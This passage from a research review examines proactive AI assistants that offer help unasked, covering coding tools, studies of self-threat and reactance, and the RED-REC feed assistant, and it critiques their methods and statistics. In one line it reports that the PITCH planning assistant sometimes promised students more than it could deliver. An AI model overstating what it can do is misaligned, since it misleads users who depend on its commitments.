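Pauses were even harder to interpret. Codellaborator treated 30 seconds without activity as a sign that the student might be stuck, but students said they were often thinking and wanted to try for themselves before asking. Yet most of the students in *Need Help?* were happy with suggestions that could appear after a 5-second pause. Perhaps this is because those suggestions appeared as one-line summaries in a side panel, which are easy to ignore, whereas Codellaborator might start typing in the student's file and so had to be watched.

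In the Codellaborator study, the AI's help rarely disrupted students while they were debugging, which accounted for 26% of their exchanges with the AI but only 7% of the disruptions. People whose program has just failed already know they have a problem, so an offer of help isn't unwelcome news. The study singles out writing new code as the stage when students most disliked interruptions, because a third of all disruptions happened then. But that stage also accounted for 38% of the exchanges, so disruptions weren't unusually frequent.

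None of the three programming studies compared offering help with providing the same help unasked, so the evidence on that difference is indirect. In an early version of ProAIDE, the chat window opened by itself. Seven developers who tried it found this intrusive and asked for a small notice they could click, which the team then built. The developers also said they often turned down suggestions because they had moved on to something else, not because they disapproved, though logs would show a rejection in either case.

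But an offer has to contain something useful. When students in the Codellaborator study finished a block of code, the assistant often just acknowledged it and asked whether they needed more help. The students ignored about half of these messages. *ProAgent* (2025) tested an assistant that used sensors to follow what people were doing, and its 20 participants also preferred useful information to being asked if they needed help. The sales manager would probably also rather hear about her two old charts than be asked whether she wants help.

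Asking permission to speak can also backfire. In another experiment from the review of voice assistants, Dubiel and colleagues had an assistant comment on people's food orders, either directly or only after checking that they wanted to hear it. People judged the direct comment more appropriate. If the remark takes five seconds, asking first doubles the interruption. This result is not an argument against asking before doing something on a person's behalf.

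### People who want opposite things

Users disagree about unprompted help even when it is well timed. One ProAIDE user wanted a review to start automatically with every commit, while another found even dismissing the notice annoying. Among the students in the Codellaborator study, three welcomed help after an error, while two feared the help would cause more errors.

In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), some people solved problems with an AI that helped when they pressed a button, and others used one that stepped in on a timer. Neither group knew the other version existed, but people in both asked for it. One person with the button wanted the AI to make a suggestion if they hadn't decided after a certain time. Another, with the timer, would have preferred a button because they found it hard to distinguish between getting some help and having the AI do the task.

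Nobody has found a reliable way to predict who will want an assistant that speaks first. In *Need Help?*, neither skill in the programming language nor experience with AI tools made a detectable difference to how much students gained. Women gained more than men, but the study had only 65 people in three groups, so that result needs to be replicated before anyone designs around it. Several students proposed a setting to turn suggestions off or change how often they appear.

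Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) let people design the assistant in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, a study published by Google DeepMind. Sixteen writers spent a week with a text editor in which they could create AI partners, choose each one's role, such as helping with ideas or revision, and set when it should speak. The partners monitored the text for moments when their help could be useful. Setting them up became a way of planning the writing, since people had to think ahead about where they would need support. The suggestions worked when they fitted the context and the writer's aim at that point, and left the writer in control.

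The researchers describe the software as a probe for exploring ideas, not a product whose efficacy they were testing. The writers had also largely requested the help themselves. Someone who creates a sceptical reader and tells it to speak up at the end of each section has agreed to the interruption, unlike someone who receives a message about their calendar because a company thought they might welcome it.

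### After the first few days

Most of the trials so far lasted under two hours, and the assistants were new to the people testing them. Nine in ten participants in *ProAgent* had never used a proactive assistant. Novelty can distort the results in either direction. Curiosity makes people open suggestions they will ignore a month later, but unfamiliarity puts people off. Some students in *Need Help?* preferred the ordinary chatbot because they already knew how to use it.

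ProAIDE gives a first hint of how use changes over time. The feature was active on 18 computers on the first day and on 8 by the fifth. Kuo and colleagues conclude that its value outlasted the initial curiosity, because the share of offers people opened stayed steady over the week and 8 of the 18 participants kept using it when they no longer had to.

A steady rate among the people who remain doesn't show steady interest, however. Suppose ten developers like the feature and open 60% of its offers, while eight dislike it and open 20%. If each gets the same number of offers, the overall rate is 42%. Now suppose the eight leave, and the ten who like it lose some interest and open only 42%. The overall rate is the same, although nearly half the users have gone and the rest are less keen. Something milder may have happened with ProAIDE, since developers can be inactive for reasons unrelated to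 the assistant, but the logs aren't enough to rule out a similar loss of interest.

The 8 of 18 people who carried on are more telling, because they did so voluntarily. But the sample is small. Even if it had been a random sample of developers, which it wasn't, the share who would keep such a feature could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 69%.

Longer studies exist, but in most of them people couldn't easily leave. Abbas and colleagues collected 336 conversations between 12 students and PITCH, the researchers' planning assistant. That total exactly matches the schedule they had set of two conversations a day for each student over 14 days, so it doesn't show how often the students would have chosen to talk. Students told PITCH about their progress and bargained over its suggestions, but they also resisted at times or stopped engaging, and PITCH sometimes promised more than it could do. The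 study had no version that waited for the student to start, so it is unclear whether people valued or disliked the morning message itself.

In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams through five weekly sessions of a university course. An AI teammate called Alex Ivy joined each team's chat for about ten minutes a week and decided for itself when to speak. In nine teams, it challenged the group when everyone agreed too quickly. In the other eight, it drew in quiet members and acknowledged remarks the others had overlooked.

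Students rated the supportive Alex as less helpful than the challenging one in every session. Teams with the supportive version also started out rating themselves lower than the others at combining ideas and dealing with disagreement, but they ended up rating themselves higher. Anyone who judged the two versions after one session, or only by helpfulness, would have picked the challenging one.

The evidence for the crossover is not very strong. The three questions about teamwork had low internal consistency (alpha = 0.64), one session was left out of the main analysis because of a technical fault, and the researchers loosened both versions' instructions after the first week, which may have helped one more than the other. Because every team had an AI that spoke unasked, the study can compare two ways of speaking first, but it can't show that either was better than an AI that waited to be asked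 or no AI at all.

Students' ratings of Alex in the same study followed what it had done that week and had little to do with the trust in AI they had reported beforehand. If that holds more widely, surveys of people's expectations may predict who will try a proactive assistant but not who will keep using it.

The products of 2026 could supply the missing evidence. Zuckerberg's figure of over 10 million people who have used Muse doesn't separate those who tried it once from those who rely on it, or those who read its messages from those who muted them. Researchers could get a better measure by giving people the same assistant with unprompted messages randomly set to on or off, letting everyone change the setting, and checking after three months who still used the assistant. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between, say, 40% and 50%, they would need nearly 400 people in each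 group. Each group would be over six times the size of the largest programming trial, but a tiny fraction of Muse's users. The researchers would also have to ask people why they had left the messages on, because some would never have found the setting.

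## Does unrequested help make people feel less capable?

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, propose that many people experience self-threat when an assistant offers unrequested help, because the offer implies that they need it. In their account, this makes people less willing to accept the help or to use the assistant again. For example, if an assistant offers to help a sales manager with her presentation, she may take this to mean that she isn't coping, and refuse to prove that she is, even if the help would save her an hour's work.

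They draw on two older theories. According to self-affirmation theory, people want to see themselves as good and capable, and become defensive when something casts doubt on this. If unrequested help does so, they may reject it or think less of the helper. Social exchange theory treats help as a pattern of give and take. Someone who asks a colleague for a favour accepts that they will owe one in return. Unrequested help breaks this pattern because the recipient never agreed to the exchange.

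Harari had already studied human helpers with Michael Parke and Jennifer Carson Marr. Maryland Smith's *When Helping Hurts the Helpers and How to Avoid It* (2021), an article from Marr's business school, describes their four studies, one of them with consultants at a multinational firm. Employees found unrequested help more threatening when it came from someone of higher status, but according to Marr, bosses didn't feel threatened when a subordinate offered to help. Presenting the offer as part of an exchange of favours seemed to reduce the threat. An AI takes orders like a subordinate but may know far more than its user, and nobody can return its favours, so it isn't clear how either finding applies.

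### The two experiments

In Harari and Amir's first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a client presentation with a consulting team. Some read that they had asked for help with ideas for the next project meeting and that the helper had agreed. Others read that a message had popped up while they were working. It began "Hey, let me help you with this" and told them to upload the data. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, and each person read one of the four versions. The unrequested help was always an offer, since nothing would happen until the worker uploaded the data.

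The workers then rated five statements about self-threat from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four were that the helper made them question their competence, challenged their ability, challenged their status and made them anxious. The fifth was that they would probably lose status by using its ideas. They also rated how willing they were to accept the help, how useful the technology was in their job, and how likely they were to recommend that their company keep using it ("future use"). For people who had read about Taylor, the technology was Microsoft Teams, which Taylor had used to send the message. The experiment therefore compares ChatGPT with Teams, rather than with a colleague, on usefulness and future use.

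The second experiment was preregistered and had 571 workers. The helper was always PPointAI, an AI add-on for PowerPoint. Some workers asked it for help, and others received the same kind of offer as before, with a question about whether to proceed. For the rest, PPointAI acted without a request, announcing that it "took the liberty of helping" and attaching a draft presentation based on the worker's data.

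| What the workers imagined | Self-threat | Willingness to accept | Usefulness | Future use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They asked Taylor | 1.83 | 6.24 | 5.79 | 80 |
| Taylor offered | 2.83 | 5.46 | 5.44 | 73 |
| They asked ChatGPT | 2.37 | 5.43 | 5.31 | 66 |
| ChatGPT offered | 2.70 | 4.91 | 5.08 | 57 |
| They asked PPointAI | 2.47 | 5.38 | 5.52 | 59 |
| PPointAI offered | 2.93 | 4.88 | 5.27 | 52 |
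| PPointAI sent a draft unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 | 5.38 | 56 |

Workers found unrequested help significantly more threatening than requested help, whichever helper offered it. The evidence was weakest for ChatGPT, where a difference at least this large would occur less than 2% of the time if the message had no effect (p = 0.015). But every average rating for self-threat was well below 4, the middle of the scale. The typical worker who received an unrequested offer from ChatGPT disagreed that it was threatening, only a little less firmly than a worker who had asked for help. Average willingness to accept the help was above the middle of the scale in all seven versions.

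### What the abstract leaves out

Someone who reads only the paper's title and abstract could conclude that unrequested help is a particular problem when it comes from an AI. In the first experiment, self-threat rose by 1.00 when Taylor offered help unasked and by only 0.33 when ChatGPT did, and the gap between these increases is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Dividing each increase by the typical spread of the ratings gives its size in standard deviations:

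ChatGPT: (2.70 − 2.37) ÷ 1.37 = 0.24

Taylor: (2.83 − 1.83) ÷ 1.23 = 0.81

If we pick one worker who received ChatGPT's offer and one who asked ChatGPT for help, the one who received the offer will report more threat about 57% of the time, assuming the ratings roughly follow a bell curve. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. For Taylor it is 72%. The effects in the second experiment were still modest, at 0.35 standard deviations for PPointAI's offer and 0.29 for its draft.

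The increase was smaller for ChatGPT because asking it for help was already more threatening than asking Taylor. When the help was unrequested, the threat did not differ significantly between the two helpers. Harari and Amir think that the custom of returning favours makes people comfortable asking a colleague, and that this comfort doesn't extend to AI. Another possibility is that some workers think using ChatGPT at all makes them look bad, so they might agree that they would lose status by using its ideas, whether or not they had asked for help.

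The abstract also leaves out the comparison between offers and unrequested action. Self-threat averaged 2.93 when PPointAI offered help and 2.84 when it attached an unrequested draft, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Harari and Amir had thought that an offer might be less threatening because it leaves the decision to the worker, but asking permission gave workers' self-image no detectable protection. However, the worker could delete the unrequested draft, and PPointAI didn't change or send anything, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that rewrites the sales manager's own slides or emails them to an investor.

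### How much self-threat explains

Workers who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help, by 0.42 points for each extra point of self-threat in the first experiment and 0.47 in the second. Harari and Amir used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In both experiments, they found that unrequested help increased self-threat, which in turn lowered willingness, usefulness and future use.

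A rough calculation from their figures suggests that self-threat explains only part of the reluctance. ChatGPT's unrequested offer raised self-threat by 0.33, which should lower willingness by 0.14 (0.33 × 0.42). Willingness actually fell by 0.52, from 5.43 to 4.91. Self-threat would account for about a quarter of that drop, assuming it affected willingness equally for ChatGPT and Taylor. In the second experiment, the same calculation gives 43% for the offer and 58% for the draft. Irritation, distrust or a dislike of pop-up messages could explain the rest.

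A mediation analysis can also find an indirect effect when the overall difference is tiny. Workers who received the unrequested draft rated PPointAI's usefulness at 5.38, compared with 5.52 among those who had asked for help. With about 190 people in each group, that difference could well be due to chance, so it would be misleading to say simply that the assistant seemed less useful because it acted unasked.

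The analysis also doesn't prove that self-threat makes people refuse. The researchers randomly assigned the messages, so the messages caused the differences in self-threat between the groups, but the researchers didn't randomly assign self-threat itself. Workers rated both their self-threat and their willingness to accept help after reading the same short text, and someone who disliked the assistant could have reported more threat and less willingness for that reason alone. A more convincing study would reduce the threat directly, for instance by reminding some people of their skills first, and check whether they then accept more unrequested help. Harari and Amir suggest that designers affirm users' competence, but they haven't tested this.

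### Programmers and capable assistants

In *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024) had 92 people imagine that they were writing code and taking longer than usual. Some imagined asking an AI called CoCreator to take over, and others imagined it offering without being asked. The researchers measured the loss of competence-based self-esteem, meaning confidence that one has the understanding and skills to do one's work. This measures feeling less capable more directly than Harari and Amir's scale does, since that scale also covers anxiety and status. The loss averaged 4.21 out of 7 after an unrequested offer and 3.45 after a request. Satisfaction with CoCreator was 3.14 after an unrequested offer and 4.23 after a request.

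CoCreator's unrequested offer was unusually blunt. It began by remarking on how long the person was taking, and said they would not be able to review the code before it went to the team. People who asked for help brought up their slowness themselves and chose to give up the review, so the criticism and the ban on checking may have caused some of the offer's negative effects. Lost self-esteem again explained only a small part of people's reluctance to use CoCreator. The unrequested offer lowered their intention to use it by 1.64 points, and by 1.41 points after the researchers adjusted for the loss of self-esteem.

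In this experiment, Diebel and colleagues measured how much users thought they knew about AI. Harari and Amir mistakenly cite it as evidence that proactive help hurts most when the AI itself shows a lot of knowledge. Diebel and colleagues estimated that the unrequested offer had almost no effect on the self-esteem of people one standard deviation below average in self-rated knowledge, but lowered it by about 1.8 points for people one standard deviation above. Perhaps people who pride themselves on understanding AI feel they have more to lose when one offers to take over. With only 92 participants, both figures are very uncertain.

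In an experiment with 199 software developers, *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) found that unrequested help caused self-threat only if the AI was more competent than the developer. Similarly, *The New Social Image* (2026) found that job satisfaction was lower with a more proactive workplace AI only when the AI was highly competent. The drop was larger when people considered their own position than when they considered a colleague's.

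These results fit the research on high-status human helpers, and they complicate Horvitz's calculation, in which better guesses normally make it more worthwhile for an assistant to speak. If people find a more capable assistant more threatening, that threat may offset some of the benefit of better guesses.

### Hurt pride or lost freedom?

People may also refuse unrequested help because they feel pushed, a response psychologists call reactance. In Brehm's 1966 theory, people who lose a freedom, or think they might, are motivated to get it back, and the option they stand to lose becomes more attractive. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, retell Brehm's example of a Mr Smith, who often plays golf on Sunday afternoons. When his wife tells him one Sunday that he will have to play because she needs him out of the house, he finds that he would much rather potter in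 his workshop, though nobody has questioned his ability at golf.

In their first experiment, Fitzsimons and Lehmann asked 130 students to choose among four recipes for a granola bar. When a health magazine recommended one of the two attractive recipes, 71% of students chose it, compared with 93% when the magazine recommended against it. Each group had only about 16 students, but students also went against the magazine's advice on an unattractive recipe. Advice from an ordinary participant in a taste test made no significant difference. In *Pushing Reactance Theory* (2025), Zhou, Li and Dillard tested how 955 people responded to advice and found that Brehm's account fitted the responses better than the alternatives.

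Reactance could explain much of the evidence for self-threat. Developers felt threatened only by an AI more competent than they were, but reactance may follow the same pattern, since the students also rebelled only against an expert. In an experiment with 135 people, Goutier, Diebel and colleagues (2024, *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*) found that unrequested help raised self-threat more when the task mattered to a person's identity. Self-affirmation theory predicts this, but reactance could also explain it, because people may guard their freedom more closely in work they care about.

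Other results help a little to distinguish the two explanations. If reactance were the main cause, workers should have minded PPointAI's unrequested draft more than its offer. They did not, but they could delete the draft, so it took away very little freedom. Diebel's 2026 thesis, *Facets of Human–AI Collaboration*, reports a further study of AI that offers to take over a task. The offer caused less self-threat and less refusal when people felt they would keep a high level of control after handing the task over. This fits reactance slightly better, because control restores some of people's freedom without indicating that they are competent.

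Harari and Amir don't try to rule out a loss of autonomy or control as a further cause. An experiment could separate the explanations by varying criticism and pressure independently. For example, an assistant might tell the sales manager that two of her charts are out of date without pressing her to update them. This might suggest she was careless, but she would still be free to decide what to do. Or it might insist on putting the company's new logo on every slide, which takes away a choice without implying anything about her ability.

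### From imagined offers to real ones

People's reactions to an imagined offer of help are weak evidence of how they would react to a real one. In the first experiment, 9% of the people who had read about ChatGPT later said they had chatted with Taylor, who didn't appear in their version. More importantly, workers who read about ChatGPT's offer never saw any ideas from it, so they couldn't find out whether the help was good. In real use, people often accept help they didn't request, as the programming trials found. In TUM's *Should AI Ask First?* (2026), an experiment with 81 learners, people accepted more help from an AI mentor that spoke first, though they felt they had less choice and control.

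*Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) describes a tool that gave writers both requested and unrequested suggestions. The researchers expected the unrequested ones to make writers feel less ownership of their text, but found no such decline. One possible reason is that both kinds appeared in the same place, and writers often couldn't tell them apart. The researchers also think that people find it easier to discard a suggestion they put no effort into requesting. Reactions varied a lot. One writer liked the suggestions about phrasing, but said of the unrequested ideas that "my territory was invaded".

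Harari and Amir picked presentations partly because other people see and judge them, which may have made unrequested help more threatening than it would be for a routine job such as filing receipts. People with vague intent, who felt more agency when the AI led, may have had less of their own work at stake. The offers in both presentation experiments were also general and mentioned no fault in the worker's slides. Users in real trials preferred specific offers, but an offer to update two old charts would show the sales manager exactly what she missed. Such an offer could be both more useful and more threatening, and these experiments can't show which would matter more to her.

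Each worker also imagined only one message, so the experiment can't show how reactions would change if the offers were repeated. Someone who gets an offer every morning may stop reading anything into it, particularly if all their colleagues get one too. Software that makes the same offer to everybody implies little about any one of them, unlike a colleague who chooses to help a particular person. But repeated offers could also make a person less confident over time.

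People can also feel less capable because the AI did the work, regardless of who suggested it. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that relying on AI at work reduces self-efficacy, or belief in one's own ability, and that actively collaborating with the AI softens this effect (reported in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*). In another study in Diebel's thesis, personnel managers and an AI each had half the say in hiring decisions. The managers could be less satisfied with the process, and a loss of competence-based self-esteem helped to explain why.

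An assistant could also weaken its users' skills without making them feel less capable. In one study from the same thesis, developers who got better code from an AI ended up knowing less about how to write such code than developers who got worse code, apparently because they had to think less.

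## Why an assistant that leads can raise the user's sense of agency

In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) report an experiment in which people felt more agency when an AI led. They studied people with vague intent, who were tired of their feed of recommended posts but couldn't say what they would rather see. Xie and Qi argue that existing software works well for people with no particular wish, who can scroll, and for people with a definite wish, who can search. Someone with a vague intent gets more of the same from the feed and doesn't know what to type in the search box.

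Xie and Qi interviewed 12 daily users of Xiaohongshu and Douyin, two Chinese apps that recommend posts and videos. All 12 had noticed their feeds becoming repetitive, and nine said they wanted something different but couldn't put it into words. Most kept scrolling. Four had opened the search bar and given up. Three had marked posts as uninteresting, but one of them then got more posts from the same category.

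People who feel they have little agency over a feed may well be right. In *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how TikTok's feed responds to signals from its users. Marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to object to a topic, but the option is hard to find. Once accounts stopped objecting, the topic often took over their feeds again. This leaves an assistant plenty of room to give users more agency.

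### The four steps of RED-REC

RED-REC is the assistant that Xie and Qi built for people with vague intent. It works in four steps:

1. It describes the feed. After the user has scrolled past about 20 posts, a button appears. Tapping it opens a panel with an observation, for example that about 75% of the posts are on food and fashion and that the user tends to pause at posts about travel.
2. It presents three or four options to click, such as more travel, less food or something completely new. There is also a text box for anything else.
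3. It asks at most one follow-up question, again with options. Someone who chose travel might pick between weekend trips, long journeys and beautiful pictures of distant places.
4. It changes the feed gradually, replacing 20% to 30% of the posts each time the feed refreshes, and tells the user that it has started.

RED-REC makes an offer and doesn't change the feed until the user accepts. But it selects which of the user's habits to mention and which options to present, so the user isn't choosing from everything in the app.

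### The comparison with a chatbot that waited

Xie and Qi tested RED-REC with 28 people aged 19 to 34. They drew about 80% of the posts in the feeds from two or three categories, such as skincare and fitness. Everyone first spent 15 minutes exploring a plain feed and 15 minutes exploring one with a search bar. Then 14 people, assigned at random, used RED-REC for another 15 minutes. The other 14 had a chatbot, built on the same language model, that displayed "How can I help you?" and waited for them to type. Xie and Qi set no goal but invited people to use the tools if the feed felt repetitive.

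No participant tried both assistants, because once one had told them that three quarters of their feed was food and fashion, they couldn't forget it before testing the other.

| Measure (averages, except the last row) | RED-REC | Chatbot that waited |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency (1–7) | 5.43 | 4.07 |
| Perceived control (1–7) | 5.14 | 4.89 |
| Categories of post viewed | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Effort (1–7) | 2.74 | 4.52 |
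| Characters typed | 6 | 73 |
| Seconds until first viewing a category that was rare in the feed | 89 | 247 |
| People who used the assistant within five minutes | 14 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

The difference in agency was large for this kind of study and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The difference in perceived control was not significant. RED-REC's users also reported less effort, although they explored more.

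The last row may matter most for designers. Of the seven people who had not opened the waiting chatbot after five minutes, four later said they hadn't known what to say and three hadn't noticed its icon. Most of the seven must have used it eventually, because the average and spread of the typing figures imply that at most three of the 14 typed nothing.

RED-REC's users explored more widely partly because it adds posts from new categories to the feed. But they also looked at each new post for 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 2.3 seconds for the original ones. They may have found the new posts more interesting, or unfamiliar posts may take longer to read.

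### Why leading might help

Xie and Qi's main explanation is that reacting to a suggestion is easier than composing a request. The sales manager who senses that her presentation is dull would have to work out why before she could ask for help. If an assistant remarks that nine of her twelve slides are bar charts, she can agree, disagree or say that the charts are fine and the titles are the problem. In RED-REC's first round, 13 of the 14 users only clicked on options. Four of the nine who came back for a third round typed something, so the options seem to have helped people form requests of their own.

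Saving people effort doesn't always give them more agency, though. In the email experiment from *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, answering the AI's questions took less work than writing instructions for it, but people felt less agency and control. People replying to an email often know roughly what they want to say, so the questions may have replaced a request they could have made themselves, which someone with a vague intent could not. This would reconcile the two results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

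Describing people's own habits to them may also raise their sense of agency by prompting them to decide something. One user already knew that the feed was repetitive but said that seeing the figure of 75% made this concrete, and that afterwards "I knew exactly what I wanted to change." Another hadn't noticed pausing at outdoor posts until the AI mentioned it, and then enjoyed the posts about hiking and camping. The experiment gave nobody an inaccurate description, so it can't show whether people were recognising an interest they already had or acquiring one because the AI mentioned it.

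A study of a different chatbot gives some support to the idea that understanding matters. Niu, Vishnuvardhan and Punnam (2025), in *Chat with the 'For You' Algorithm*, built TKGPT, which let people discuss what they wanted to see and then changed the TikTok videos that came next. Fifty people used it and rated several statements from −3 to 3. People who said TKGPT had helped them understand how recommendations are made tended to feel more in control of what they watched, a fairly strong association (standardised coefficient 0.62). Neither the relevance nor the variety of the videos was significantly associated with control in the same analysis. But all the ratings came from one questionnaire, and people who felt in control may have assumed that they understood the system.

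People also learn what they can ask for by seeing options. One of RED-REC's users compared the options to the menu at an unfamiliar restaurant. Another would never have thought of typing "surprise me with something new", but immediately recognised it as the right request. Offering options addresses the blank-page problem, which also occurs outside the laboratory. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) found that students asked nothing in about 21% of the sessions they opened with an assistant for computer-science courses. Some may have opened it by accident, but others probably didn't know where to begin.

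The same students left 65% of the assistant's questions unanswered, so asking a question often isn't enough for an AI to draw people into a conversation. Perhaps the students already had what they came for, or replying would have taken more thought than clicking.

The remaining explanation is that nothing changes until the user chooses. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021), people mostly said that recommendations and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, made them feel less in control, especially when suggestions were hard to decline. A playlist for saving videos to watch later helped, because people could put off a tempting video without losing it. RED-REC similarly lets people ignore the panel and keep scrolling.

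TKGPT's first version was harder to ignore. In a pilot with 14 students, it took over the screen after every ten videos. The students' average rating for whether it gave them control was exactly neutral, and four found the interruptions annoying. For the study with 50 people, Niu and colleagues made the chatbot appear after the tenth video and then send a notification only if somebody skipped three videos in a row. The average rating for control was 1.42 on the scale from −3 to 3, and most people did not find the chatbot distracting. However, the researchers had also improved the videos and how the chatbot chose them, so the gentler timing may explain only part of the improvement.

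### What the RED-REC experiment leaves open

Besides speaking first, RED-REC described the feed, presented options and guided people with a follow-up question. The waiting chatbot did none of these, although Xie and Qi write that "only the initiation dynamic differed" between their two assistants. Any of these features could have raised agency without the AI making the first move. A chatbot that waited for people to open it and then showed the same description and options might have done just as well.

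RED-REC's first move was also very small. Xie and Qi describe a design in which the user taps a button before the AI says anything. One of their interviewees had dismissed an assistant that analysed the feed only on request, saying that anyone who had to press a button might as well search. RED-REC's button differs because it appears by itself at a chosen moment. Still, the experiment compared an assistant that invited people to tap with one that had an icon they could tap, so it provides little evidence about an assistant that sends messages to people's phones at breakfast.

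The waiting chatbot may also have been an unusually weak comparison. Xie and Qi report agency ratings only for the two assistants, not for the plain feed or the search bar. The waiting chatbot's score of 4.07 is almost exactly in the middle of the scale. RED-REC may have raised people's sense of agency, but the waiting chatbot may also have lowered it by giving them an empty text box they didn't know how to use.

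Slow starters can't account for the whole difference. If the seven people who opened the waiting chatbot promptly had reported as much agency as RED-REC's users, an average of 5.43, the other seven would have had to average 2.71 to bring the group down to 4.07. Ratings split that way would have a standard deviation of at least 1.41, but the reported figure is 1.22. So the prompt starters must also have reported less agency, on average, than RED-REC's users.

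The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Xie and Qi measured the sense of agency by having people rate three statements: that they understood why the system recommended the content, that they felt they were actively exploring rather than passively receiving, and that they had influence over the recommendations. An assistant that explains what is in the feed will do well on the first statement, even if its users feel no more responsible for what happens. But that statement is unlikely to explain the whole result. The average of the three ratings rose by 1.36 points, or about 4.1 points in total. Even if the rating for understanding had risen by 2 points, the other two would have had to rise by about 1 point on average.

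Xie and Qi say they adapted these statements from the TKGPT study. But in that study, Niu and colleagues measured agency with a single statement, "I felt in control over my watching experience", and treated understanding as a separate factor that might predict agency. Xie and Qi included understanding in their agency scale and put a statement very like Niu's in their perceived control scale, on which the two assistants did not differ significantly. So there is no clear evidence that RED-REC raised agency as the earlier study defined it.

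Xie and Qi's data are too limited to support their further conclusion that the AI's first move did not make people feel less in control. Perceived control was 0.25 points higher with RED-REC, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from about −0.5 to +1.0, so RED-REC could have reduced perceived control by half a point. For agency, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.2, so whatever the three statements measure probably increased, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

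There are other reasons for caution. Xie and Qi have email addresses at Xiaohongshu, which runs one of the apps they studied, and they used posts from that app. Their paper wrongly credits Meurisch and colleagues' survey of expectations to "Yoon et al." and the TKGPT study to "van der Tuin et al." They also report in one place that 11 of the 14 people whose chatbot waited for them to speak would have preferred the AI to speak first, and in another that five explicitly said so. They may have counted in different ways, but they don't explain the difference. The main result may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

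### Evidence from larger studies

In the closest larger experiment, *Critiquing for Music Exploration in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Cai, Jin and Chen, 2021) asked 107 people to discover different types of music with a chatbot and build a playlist of 20 songs. One group had to ask for any changes themselves, such as a faster tempo. The chatbots for the other two groups could also suggest changes, either when people pressed a button or, unasked, after they had skipped three songs in a row or listened to five. One of these two chatbots stayed close to people's tastes, and the other led them towards more varied music.

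People rated the recommendations as more pleasantly surprising with the chatbot that stayed close to their tastes (5.22 out of 7, compared with 4.26 when only the user could propose changes) and as more diverse with the chatbot that aimed for variety (5.25 compared with 4.40). Perceived control averaged above 5 in every group and did not differ significantly between them. These results agree with RED-REC's on exploration and control. Cai and colleagues had calculated that they would need 111 to 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they too could have missed a modest loss of control.

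In the logs, the content of a suggestion seems to have mattered more than whether the user had requested it. With the chatbot that stayed close to their tastes, people accepted 92.1% of unrequested suggestions and 92.6% of requested ones. The figures for the other chatbot were 80.7% and 77.4%. But people choose when to request a suggestion, so the two kinds may have come at different moments. About half of those who requested a suggestion did so after accepting an unrequested one, and they may have learned from it what the chatbot could do.

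*Task oriented user evaluation on critiquing based recommendation*, a follow-up with 292 people, compared an ordinary search for suitable items with open-ended exploration of different types of items. Whether users or the system made the suggestions was more likely to affect people's impressions when they were exploring. This fits the idea that leading helps most when people don't have a definite request, though bad leading could also do more harm in such tasks.

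TKGPT's users mostly wanted videos that suited interests they already had, such as country music or dog training. On average, they disagreed that they intended to explore videos they didn't usually watch (−1.46 on the scale from −3 to 3). Some still found it hard to explain what they wanted, especially when it was a mood rather than a topic. So a person can have trouble making a request even when their intent isn't vague in Xie and Qi's sense.

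The largest recent experiment, *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026), had 401 people write about things they were grateful for or write a letter to somebody they appreciated. For about half of them, the AI asked a reflective question, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby, after 20 seconds without typing. For the rest, it suggested the next words after about one second, and they could press Tab to accept.

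People felt more strongly that the text was their own when the AI asked questions than when it suggested words. Those who received suggestions found the software easier to use, but the more they accepted, the less ownership and control they tended to report. Letting the user choose before anything changes therefore isn't enough, because pressing Tab is also a choice. What people choose may matter more, since RED-REC's users picked a direction, whereas these writers accepted sentences about their own feelings. The correlation could also arise because people who cared less about the exercise accepted more suggestions.

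Both versions offered help unasked, so the experiment can't show whether people would have felt more agency with an assistant that waited. Some people never noticed the questions, which is a practical problem with gentle offers. In Xie and Qi's study, three people also missed the waiting chatbot's icon.

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends that writing assistants make suggestions only on request, because unrequested ones can break concentration and make writers feel managed. Yet even when writers had to ask for suggestions, they felt less ownership of the text than when they wrote unaided. The paper also acknowledges that people may miss out on helpful suggestions if they have to remember to ask. Its advice seems best suited to writers who know what they want to say and occasionally want help with a phrase.

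### Asking before creating

An assistant can also lead after the user has made the first move. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* describes the Proactive Co-Creator, a Google DeepMind tool for making images, stories and videos. The user begins with a request, such as a picture of a cat hosting a party for its bunny friends. Before generating anything, the tool asks three questions about details the request left open, whereas most image generators would fill in those details themselves. Each question has three to five possible answers and a "You Decide" button that leaves the choice to the AI.

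It also draws a diagram of the picture's proposed contents. Things the user mentioned have solid borders, and things the AI has assumed, such as a patio, have dashed ones. The user can change or delete any of them before the tool generates anything. The researchers reason that a polished picture anchors people's thinking. Someone who sees the party on a patio may adjust the lighting and never consider setting the party in a submarine.

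Eight people from the researchers' own institution used the tool for half an hour. All eight said its questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did, and seven said the same about control. One designer found that the questions exposed assumptions and details they hadn't thought through. As with RED-REC, the AI's questions seem to have helped people form an intention.

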